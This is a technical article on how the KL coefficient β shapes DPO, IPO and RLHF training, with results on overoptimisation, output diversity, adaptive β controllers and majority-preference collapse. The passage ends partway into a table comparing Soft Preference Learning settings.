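The target of 2.2/β for M assumes that the data show a 90% preference. Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of the time and no finite M minimises the loss. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.105 when M is 22 nats, 0.012 at 44 and 0.001 at 66, and it keeps falling as M grows.

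Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best policy in this case gives the rejected response zero probability at any β. A few more labels per pair may not help, because if 80% of raters prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible responses, comparing each pair once, with preferences that fit a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top-ranked response at every KL coefficient they tried. DPO also drives the probability of any response that never wins in the dataset to zero, whatever the coefficient. They expect responses that never win to be much more common in real data. A language model has so many possible responses that most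 of those in a dataset appear only once or twice, and many of them never win.

Real training runs stop long before this limit. In a simplified case where gradient descent adjusts M directly, M for a well-fitted pair grows with the logarithm of training time. Doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate adds 0.69/β to M, which is 7 nats at β = 0.1 and 69 nats at β = 0.01. β therefore sets how fast the policy sharpens, while the learning rate and the stopping time determine how much it has sharpened by the end of training.

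For the same reason, β can still be useful in a run of fixed length. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO suppresses all features of rejected responses, good and bad, and that this reduces variety. DPO can also suppress the token that ends a response, which would explain why outputs grow longer during training. The paper proposes using β to regulate this suppression. A higher β slows it, but no value of β stops it when each pair has only one label.

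A reward model trained on the same labels would in theory also have to assign infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit such data and return finite scores, partly because developers regularise them. This leaves the KL penalty a finite reward gap to balance. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it skips the reward model.

The loss also doesn't determine where the probability goes, because M depends only on the two responses in a pair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and two labels, one favouring the first response over the second and the other the reverse. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss. One such policy gives them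 50% each, while another gives nearly all the probability to the third response, which nobody rated. The first policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second almost none, though β and the loss are the same for both. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows more generally that when each pair has one label, some optimal policies give almost no probability to any of the preferred responses in the training data.

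Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference between two paths. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Training often concentrated probability on a few paths outside the preference data, with similar trends across this fifty-fold range of β. However, the DPO runs were noisy, and one preference is far less data than any real project would use.

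One remedy is to restore an explicit penalty, as in HyPO, a hybrid method that Raheja and Pochhi describe in their survey. HyPO adds a KL term, computed on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. This term can reflect probability moving to responses outside the dataset, which the DPO loss alone cannot.

### A finite target with IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite shift to the way Bradley-Terry converts preferences into rewards. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of some function of p minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that its response is preferred to a comparison response. RLHF and DPO correspond to the function log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this function by 2.3, as much as raising p from 0.5 to 0.91.

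Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses p itself. The same two improvements then earn 0.009 and 0.41 points. Since p cannot exceed 1, even a unanimous preference has a limited reward. The resulting loss for a pair is

(M − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the KL coefficient, in the role of β. The target for M is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01. If M overshoots the target, the loss rises again and training pulls the policy back, which the DPO loss never does for a pair with one label.

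Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and every rater prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% probability at any β, while IPO's gives it 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. IPO thus restores the coefficient's effect, but a small coefficient can still nearly eliminate the second response. If raters instead split 80 to 20 and the data contain many labels for the pair, IPO's optimal M, here the log-odds of the first response over the second, falls from 0.5/τ to 0.3/τ.

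*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) quantifies a drawback of the fixed target. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. At τ = 0.1, this happens whenever the rejected response is more than 148 times as likely under the reference model. Gaps of that size are ordinary for long texts, because 20 extra tokens at 1 nat each lower the preferred response's log-probability by 20 nats. RLHF with a finite reward gap can also leave the rejected response more likely, which is arguably how a penalty for leaving the reference model should work.

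IPO coefficients also need care in comparisons because the target can be defined differently. Raheja and Pochhi's survey and Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study both write the loss as (βM − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β. A coefficient of 0.1 then gives a target of 10 nats, rather than the 5 nats it would give with a target of 1/(2β).

### Values in published recipes

The original DPO paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues noted that they had not meaningfully tuned β for the summaries, so their results might understate what DPO could do. With both models sampled at temperature zero, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. DPO's win rate also fell much less at higher temperatures. A sharper policy would behave this way, since its samples would stay close to its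 most likely response, but the experiment did not measure how varied the samples were.

Rafailov and colleagues varied β in a simpler task, where GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the result was. They trained DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL. The classifier's scores decided every label, so no pair had a split preference, and without split preferences DPO's optimum does not depend on β. The runs still produced a good range of trade-offs, perhaps partly because the policy was evaluated after every 100 steps of training. The plot therefore combines the effect of β with the effect of stopping at different times.

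In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) kept β = 0.1 when they trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than always choosing the worst, to make the data more varied and the task harder.

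After one epoch, the Zephyr model ranked every training pair correctly, a clear sign of overfitting, but this did not hurt its scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The final model trained for three epochs. A pair counts as correctly ranked whenever M is positive, so M could keep growing through the second and third epochs without changing accuracy. Both benchmarks score single answers, so they could not have detected a loss of variety.

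The learning rate probably mattered more than β to DPO's early success. DPO appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert it spread only after people found the right data and "surprisingly low learning rates", with Zephyr as the first popular model that October. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, 40 times lower than their rate for supervised fine-tuning. The original DPO paper used 10⁻⁶. A low rate limits how far M can grow before training ends, which readers of the formula might expect β to do.

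*Tulu 3* chose the loss before tuning the coefficient. It compared ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, using UltraFeedback and an early version of its model. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so *Tulu 3* tuned that loss further and settled on β = 5 for both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. For responses longer than 50 tokens, this setting constrains the model less than ordinary DPO does at β = 0.1.

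For the larger Tulu model, the team also compared learning rates on two mixtures of preference data. *Olmo 3* kept the same loss and the β of 5 in 2025, but the two model families share a training approach, so this reuse is weak evidence that 5 is the best value.

### How quality changes with β

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether direct methods overoptimise in the way Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − βM), which has no gradient once M exceeds 1/β. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

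With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the final KL increased. Runs with a small β did best after about a quarter of an epoch, or 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as their KL kept growing. Stopping them at that point would have worked better than training on the remaining three quarters of the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. A simple quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

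For the same β, IPO ended at a lower KL than the other losses and overoptimised less. At 6.9 billion parameters it barely overoptimised. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss also stops at a finite M, possibly because SLiC does nothing about a pair that has overshot, whereas IPO pulls it back.

At the same β, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost at once. Gao and colleagues, who used a separate reward model, had found that the size of the reward model affected where quality peaked but the size of the policy hardly did. The two findings are compatible because in DPO a single network is both the policy and the reward model.

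A developer cannot choose β from the training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. The probability of preferred responses fell during training, and a moderate fall was associated with better summaries but a large fall with worse ones.

A high β did not prevent models from exploiting response length. Raters often prefer longer responses, and models trained with DPO tend to exaggerate this preference. In the 2024 runs, response length explained more of the policy's shift from the reference model when β was high. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model kept close to the reference relies on the simplest feature available. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove overoptimisation.

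*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that some datasets have no good β. It constructs an example in which a small β leads DPO to overoptimise, while a large one keeps the policy too close to the reference model. The paper proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than KL when a response becomes many times more likely than under the reference model. In the example, DPO at its best β needs exponentially more data to match this method. Because the example is a deliberately constructed worst case, it shows that tuning β is not guaranteed to work, but it is weak evidence about typical datasets.

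### Trying other values without retraining

Each value in a sweep normally costs a training run. Decoding-time realignment avoids most of this cost by approximating other values of β while the model generates text. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy. If a model is optimal at β, then the policy for another coefficient β′ satisfies

log target′(y) = (1 − λ) log ref(y) + λ log target(y) + constant, with λ = β/β′.

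In the three-response example from the first section, the reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the policy for β = 0.1 has probabilities 0.18, 0.79 and 0.03. Setting λ = 0.5 averages the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities. Normalising the result gives 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, which is exactly the policy for β = 0.2. Setting λ = 2 extrapolates to β = 0.05, and setting λ = 0 returns the reference model.

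A language model cannot apply this formula to whole responses, because it would have to normalise over every possible response. Realignment instead mixes the two models' logits at each token and samples from the result. This is an approximation, because the exact policy's probability for each token also depends on how good the continuations after it are likely to be, and mixing logits one token at a time cannot fully account for that. Generation also takes about twice as much compute, since both models have to run.

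The method lets a developer compare several strengths on real prompts, then retrain at the most promising one or keep the mixture. A λ below 1 restores some of the reference model's variety but gives up some alignment strength. The label β/λ is correct only if the trained model reached its optimum. DPO training with one label per pair has no finite optimum, so for a model trained this way λ is better understood as a mixing weight between two existing models than as a new value of β.

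### Changing β during training

β-DPO and ε-DPO adjust the coefficient to the data. β-DPO sets a value for each batch, raising β when the batch's average margin between preferred and rejected responses is above its running average and lowering it when the margin is below. ε-DPO works on single pairs. It checks whether a slightly higher or lower β would separate the two responses better, and estimates the answer by reusing the logits of the policy and the reference model, much as decoding-time realignment does.

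Chai compares both with a controller called DualLoop-DPO, which has two rules. The fast rule multiplies a base value of β by (1 + 4H), where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch. If H is 0.5, β triples. The slow rule resembles the 2019 controller for PPO. It tracks a smoothed average of the KL and changes the base value at each step:

new base β = base β × exp(0.01 × (KL − target)/target).

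The target KL is 0.04. The base value of β starts at 0.1 and must stay between 0.05 and 2. If the smoothed KL is 0.06, the base value rises by 0.5% per step. If the smoothed KL is within 10% of the target, the rule does not change β.

The fast rule raises β to make the model learn more from difficult pairs, while the slow rule raises it to hold the model back. The slow rule's logic holds in PPO, but in DPO the gradient for a pair with one label increases M at every β, so a higher β can at best slow that increase. Under plain gradient descent, it does so only once βM has passed 1.28. The slow rule may therefore have the wrong sign early in training, when most pairs are still below that value.

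Chai tested the controller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 300 UltraFeedback pairs, 120 training steps and one random seed. Of the three fixed β values tried (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), 0.2 did best, but a higher value might do better. Two AI judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared responses to 200 new prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 87% of comparisons with the original model and 86% with the fixed-β model. Removing the smoothing lowered its win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing the fast rule lowered it to 80%.

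These results are hard to reconcile. In the earlier sweep, the fixed-β model beat the original model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. Under Bradley-Terry, two models that beat a third by about the same margin should be nearly even against each other. The sweep's small sample of 50 prompts might explain some of the difference, and the judges may also have been responding to a stylistic feature. On a safety test, every DPO variant lost to the original model, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of the time.

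The controller won 91% of comparisons against β-DPO and ε-DPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but only 64% with Gemini. Chai did not measure the variety of responses, so these experiments do not test whether an adaptive β can raise win rates while sharpening the model less than a fixed β does.

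## Experiments that vary the coefficient and measure diversity

The formula for the optimal policy implies that a large β should keep a model's outputs about as varied as the reference model's. Four groups have tested this by changing the penalty in reinforcement learning and measuring how varied the outputs were. Three found more variety with a larger penalty, as Mukobi and colleagues had with SuperHF's different form of KL. But Kirk and colleagues, whose study of diversity is the most thorough of the four, found that the outputs became less varied and generally worse when they raised β.

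### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues worked with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the Reddit summarisation task. They compared three ways of producing a summary:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on human-written summaries.
- **RLHF** continues from the supervised model, using PPO with β = 0.05.
- **Best-of-16** applies best-of-n sampling to the supervised model, with n = 16.

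GPT-4 then compared the results with human-written summaries. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same on news articles, which were outside the fine-tuning data. The KL divergence between best-of-16 and the distribution it samples from is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, so a better win rate on this task does not require a large KL.

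RLHF made the 16 summaries of a single post much more alike in both their n-grams and their embeddings. A third measure, which uses a classifier to count contradictions and entailments between sentences, showed no meaningful difference. Across posts, RLHF reduced variety only a little. Best-of-16 did not reduce it on the n-gram and embedding measures, so the reward model's preferences alone cannot explain the loss across posts. Kirk and colleagues did not report how varied the best-of-16 summaries were within a post, where RLHF reduced variety most.

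They published exact figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, also at β = 0.05. The table gives scores for supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. Higher scores mean more variety.

| OPT model size | N-grams, same post | Embeddings, same post | N-grams, different posts | Embeddings, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
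| 1.3 billion | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

An embedding score of 0.06 means that pairs of summaries of the same post had an average cosine similarity of 0.94. The largest model therefore wrote almost the same summary each time for a given post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before RLHF. This is mode collapse within each prompt, as the formula predicts.

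The result may not carry over to longer text. In early tests on instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures are better suited to short outputs. RLHF also made the answers longer, which affects most diversity scores.

### A larger β did not restore diversity

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 to test whether a larger penalty restores some of the lost variety, as it should if it holds the policy near the supervised model. Higher values reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, and win rates generally fell too.

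This contradicts the formula for the optimum. If the rewards of a post's possible summaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 is only 0.5 nats from the supervised model, so its summaries should be nearly as varied. But the policy trained at β = 0.05 had already lost much of the supervised model's variety, and the one trained at β = 1 had even less. Lowering β can sometimes flatten a policy before sharpening it, but that doesn't explain this result, because the policy at β = 1 should still resemble the supervised model.

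The runs with a large β most likely did not converge to their optimum. Kirk and colleagues do not explain why, but their training settings suggest two possible reasons.

One is overshooting. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, where the KL is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first update follows the reward alone, whatever β is. If the steps are large, the policy can move past an optimum that is only half a nat away. Kirk and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the one that gave the highest reward, but they don't describe a separate search for each β.

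The other is noise, which their PPO code amplified by normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better each token turned out than expected). Normalising keeps the updates large even when little remains to be gained, so close to the optimum they are mostly noise. Random updates can narrow a policy, because a token reinforced by chance appears more often in later samples and gets more chances to be reinforced.

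Measuring the final KL at each β would help distinguish these explanations from a fault in the penalty itself, but Kirk and colleagues plotted KL only for their main models. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) did measure it, using coefficients of 0, 5, 50 and 500. These are large because the reward, a negative squared error, is also large. As expected, higher coefficients gave a lower KL and a smaller improvement on the target measure.

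Random variation between runs is another possible explanation. The error bars on within-post diversity in the sweep show the spread across posts, not across repeated training runs, and Brown and colleagues attribute the irregularities in their own PPO sweeps to noise. But the noise would have to be very large to hide the effect of a hundredfold change in β.

Changing the constraint during sampling, without retraining, avoids all these problems. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) uses a learned value function to adjust the model's probabilities during sampling, and a single parameter sets how strongly. On a task that penalised toxic Reddit comments, loosening the constraint generally improved performance and reduced entropy. This is the expected trade-off, and finding it without retraining suggests that training caused the reversal in Kirk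 and colleagues' sweep. Developers do have to train, however, and the sweep shows that raising β in an ordinary PPO set-up may not restore variety.

### Curiosity-driven RLHF

A later comparison over a narrower range of β had the opposite result. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with β at 0.05 and 0.075. The larger value gave more varied outputs and a lower score from the reward model. At the optimum, a reward gap of 0.2 between two outputs would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by 55 when β is 0.05 and by 14 when β is 0.075.

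They also raised the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0, which increased variety too, but by less. A higher temperature makes the policy sample less likely tokens more often but leaves the reward and the penalty the same, so it should have less effect on the final policy.

In their main experiments, they trained four models on Reddit summaries, drew ten outputs for each of 2,000 prompts, and measured, among other things, distinct n-grams and average embedding similarity. The arrows again point from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF.

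| Model | β | Distinct n-grams | Embedding similarity | Gain in reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.05 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.05 | 0.36 → 0.12 | 0.54 → 0.76 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 1.01 |

The model with the largest β lost the least variety and gained the least reward. This is only suggestive, since the models differ in other ways. The two Llama models are the closest match, because they shared a reward model and a policy learning rate on this task, but one is about three times the size of the other. Factors other than β can also have a large effect on variety. The two Gemma models had the same β and nearly the same gain in reward, yet the n-gram score fell by 47% in the smaller model and by 67% in the larger one.

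Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to keep variety without raising β. Their method gives the policy a bonus for choosing a token other than its most likely one, and the bonus is larger when the result is harder for a small network to predict. The bonus for an unusual choice shrinks as the policy repeats it, because the network learns to predict the result. With Gemma-2B at β = 0.05, this raised the n-gram score from 0.21 to 0.28, and the reward score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. Ordinary RLHF had therefore lost more variety than was necessary to reach its reward, though the new n-gram score was still well below the supervised model's 0.40.

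The improvement was less clear when GPT-4 judged diversity. Given two sets of ten summaries, it picked the curiosity-driven model's set as more diverse in 46% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 50 prompts per model.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also gives diversity its own weight in the reward. Raising that weight made the model's responses steadily more varied in meaning and had little effect on its role-playing quality. Bonuses like these change the objective, so the formula no longer gives the best policy, and β is no longer the only control over sharpness.

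### Models that write safety-test questions

Some developers train one language model to write questions that test the safety of another. These questions need to vary widely, because versions of the same question reveal only one weakness.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model for this purpose. They weighted the KL penalty at 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4 and the reinforcement learning loss at the remainder, so a KL weight of 0.4 corresponds roughly to a β of 0.67 (0.4/0.6). The table shows three measures of variety. One of these, Self-BLEU, measures the overlap in wording between each question and the others, so a higher value means less variety.

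| KL weight | Approximate β | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |

At the lowest KL weight, 78% of the questions contained the same word. The true loss of diversity was probably greater, because Perez and colleagues discarded exact duplicates before measuring it.

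Variety barely changed at a coefficient of 0.40, but most of it was gone by 0.35. The formula can produce such a jump when a rare kind of output earns a high reward. Suppose one family of questions makes up a millionth of the starting model's output, and every question in it scores higher than all other questions by the same amount. If the family's share is 18% at a coefficient of 0.40, it rises to 80% at 0.35 and over 99% at 0.30. A sweep with widely spaced coefficients could miss the transition and find only models that have barely changed or have already collapsed.

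Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, using PPO with a default β of 0.001 and with values above and below it. Larger values increased diversity but lowered quality, and no value achieved high levels of both. Adding a bonus for outputs unlike earlier ones gave more diversity at similar quality. Raising the sampling temperature, even to 2.0, was much less effective than this bonus. An entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meanings but left the overlap in wording unchanged.

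Two features of the measurement complicate the comparison with the formula. Hong and colleagues evaluated everything the model generated during training, so their scores mix early outputs, when the policy was still close to the reference model, with later ones. They also pooled the outputs from many prompts, which combines variety within a prompt with variety across prompts. Their scores are a fair measure of how many different tests a whole run produces, but they do not show how sharp the final policy is.

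### Why measured diversity departs from the formula

Unfinished training usually leaves a policy more varied than its optimum. The rewards in Hong and colleagues' work lay between 0 and 1. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by e^100 at the optimum. The optimal policy would therefore already have collapsed, and moderate changes in β around that value should have made hardly any difference to it. They did make a difference, as one would expect from runs that stopped far short of the optimum and from diversity scores that included their early outputs. Stopping early cannot explain why the policies with a large β in Kirk and colleagues' sweep had too little variety.

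In Sun and colleagues' training curves for Gemma-2B, the n-gram score under ordinary RLHF dropped early and stayed low for the rest of the run, so stopping such a run halfway would preserve little of the variety.

Errors in the reward model remove variety that the raters never objected to. A reward model will rarely give two equally good summaries exactly the same score. If it scores one of them 0.1 higher by mistake, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 multiplies that summary's odds over the other by e^2, or about 7.4. The reward model that Kirk and colleagues used agreed with the human choice in 76% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between raters, but some is probably error of this kind.

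These errors weaken the link between β and quality without contradicting the formula, which applies to whatever reward the training uses, accurate or not. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a smaller β helped overall only with the largest reward models, but scores on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, were highest at the lowest β. GPT-4 judged that benchmark, and the reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences. The same sweep can therefore show a smaller β helping or hurting, depending on the judge.

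A KL penalty cannot preserve diversity that the reference model has already lost. Before reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on selected examples of its own output, which lowered the share of unique three-word sequences from 70.5% to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.40 then lowered it by only another 1.1 percentage points.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that the RLHF objective does not require a policy to cover all acceptable responses, so even a broad reference model does not guarantee diverse outputs.

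**The choice of measure** can hide a loss of variety, as it could have with the Olmo 3 reasoning model's stories. When Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback using RLHF at β = 0.05, distinct n-grams rose from 0.21 to 0.23, but average embedding similarity also rose, from 0.64 to 0.73. A researcher who counted only n-grams could have concluded that RLHF had not reduced the model's diversity.

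Length can also distort diversity scores. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning sometimes shortened a model's stories, so it added a penalty for stories shorter than the original model's average. The sweeps of β had no such control, although some of their n-gram scores correct for length.

A policy's entropy can stay constant while its outputs grow more alike, so entropy is not a safe substitute for comparing the outputs. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found this in image generators trained on human feedback, and proposes measuring entropy in a space that reflects what people see. Language models produce their outputs differently, so the same failure may not occur in text, but token-level entropy is also a poor measure of whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

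## When raters disagree: majority preferences and Soft Preference Learning

A small β reduces the variety of a model's answers, and some of the lost answers are ones that a minority of raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues derive how strongly preference training favours the majority and propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives the model's entropy its own coefficient. Whether favouring the majority is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed.

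### How β turns a vote into a probability

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. A reward model fitted to all their votes has the lowest loss when its predicted share equals p, so under Bradley-Terry the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by e^(gap/β), which gives

target(y)/target(y′) = ref(y)/ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

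Slocum and colleagues write this as a weight for each response, proportional to ref(y) × p^(1/β). If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and raters split 80 to 20, the odds in favour of the majority response are 4 to 1 at β = 1 and 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1, at β = 0.1. The table gives the majority response's probability for three splits, again with equal reference probabilities.

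| Share of raters | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | about 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | about 100% |

With more than two responses, p becomes the share of raters who like a response best, provided one set of rewards can describe everyone's rankings. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, where four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. With equal reference probabilities, a model trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 would output the most popular policy 99.996% of the time.

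They also argue that when a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy will still nearly always choose one of them, but this is true only when β is very small. A 52 to 48 preference becomes odds of about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01 but only 2.2 to 1 at β = 0.1.

These figures assume that the reward keeps its Bradley-Terry scale, on which a gap of 1.39 means an 80 to 20 split. Normalising the rewards breaks this link, as does reducing several votes on a pair to a single majority label, because that removes the split from the reward model's training data.

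Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how far real reward models depart from the assumption. They trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs with four raters per pair. The model trained on majority labels predicted an average vote share for its higher-scored response of 79% on pairs where the raters agreed and 66% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. At β = 0.1, the formula turns a 66% share into odds of about 760 to 1. Training on every individual vote lowered the figure for ties to 58%, or odds of about 25 to 1. Even the model trained on every vote produced similar reward gaps on pairs that divided the raters and pairs where they agreed. The formula therefore amplifies the reward model's estimate of the vote, which can be far more lopsided than the vote itself.

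### Preference collapse and the reference model

Setting β = 1 removes the exponent but leaves the reference probabilities in the weights. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a response that the reference model gives a probability of 10%, and the other 20% prefer one that it gives 90%. The weights at β = 1 are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the policy gives the majority's choice only 31% of the time. A β of about 0.39 would reproduce the 80% for this pair, but a pair with different reference odds or a different vote would need a different β.

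A University of Pennsylvania team uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where the trained model almost ignores a minority's preference. A small β can cause this by amplifying the majority's preference. A reference model that strongly favours some responses over others can cause it even at β = 1, and the responses the trained model then almost never produces may be the ones most raters prefer.

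A reference model normally gives two long texts very different probabilities. When the team sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in length probably explain part of this. But comparing individual texts overstates the effect on opinions, because a model can express a view often even if each of its millions of possible wordings is very unlikely. How often a user would see the view depends on the total probability of all those wordings.

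The team's remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with the policy's entropy, at a weight of exactly 1. The policy then maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)].

At the maximum, r(y) − log π(y) must be the same for every response, so π(y) is proportional to e^r(y). The policy's odds between two responses then equal the odds in the vote and don't depend on the reference model. The team proved that no other penalty based only on the policy's own probability for a response makes these odds match, apart from variants that add a constant to the objective.

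Without the reference model, language models produce gibberish again. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token strings, almost all of them meaningless. Their combined probability would stay below that of one good response only if their rewards were more than 100 points lower, and reward model training doesn't ensure that. When the team trained OPT-1.3B with the pure matching objective, the model's perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability it gave each token it generated) was over 2,000, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

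A conditional version therefore uses the matching penalty only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. The team tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. These values make sense only for single tokens, since a whole response almost never has so high a probability. The team also measured the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of generated responses. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the conditional version with a threshold of 0.3 reduced this mismatch by about 30%, from 2.23 to 1.57 nats.

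This version also made the model's responses less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 under ordinary RLHF to 0.79, and increased their average length from 108 tokens to 254. A model can therefore match the reward model's preferences between pairs of responses more closely without becoming more varied.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

SPL keeps the reference model but controls its influence separately. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

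KL = H(π, ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log ref(y) over the policy's outputs, which is large when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary preference training multiplies both by β. SPL gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

expected reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, ref).

The best policy gives each response a weight of ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α), which for a vote between two responses is ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Setting α = β restores the ordinary optimum. At α = 1, the policy reproduces the vote except for the reference model's remaining influence, which shrinks as β falls. In the example where the reference model gave the majority's choice 10%, α = 1 and β = 0.1 raise its probability to 76%, close to the raters' 80%. With α = 1 and β = 0, SPL becomes the pure matching objective, which can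 produce gibberish.

In their conference slides, Slocum and colleagues write the same weight as (ref(y) × p^(1/β))^(β/α), which shows that the exponent β/α applies to the whole ordinary optimum, including the reference model. If the reference model makes one of two equally good responses 100 times as likely as the other, ordinary training keeps that ratio, but SPL with α/β = 2 reduces it to 10 to 1. Raising β moves the policy towards the reference model, while raising α moves it towards giving every response the same probability.

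The three-response example from the first section, in which the reference model favours A but B has the highest reward, shows the difference.

| Entropy weight α | Cross-entropy weight β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
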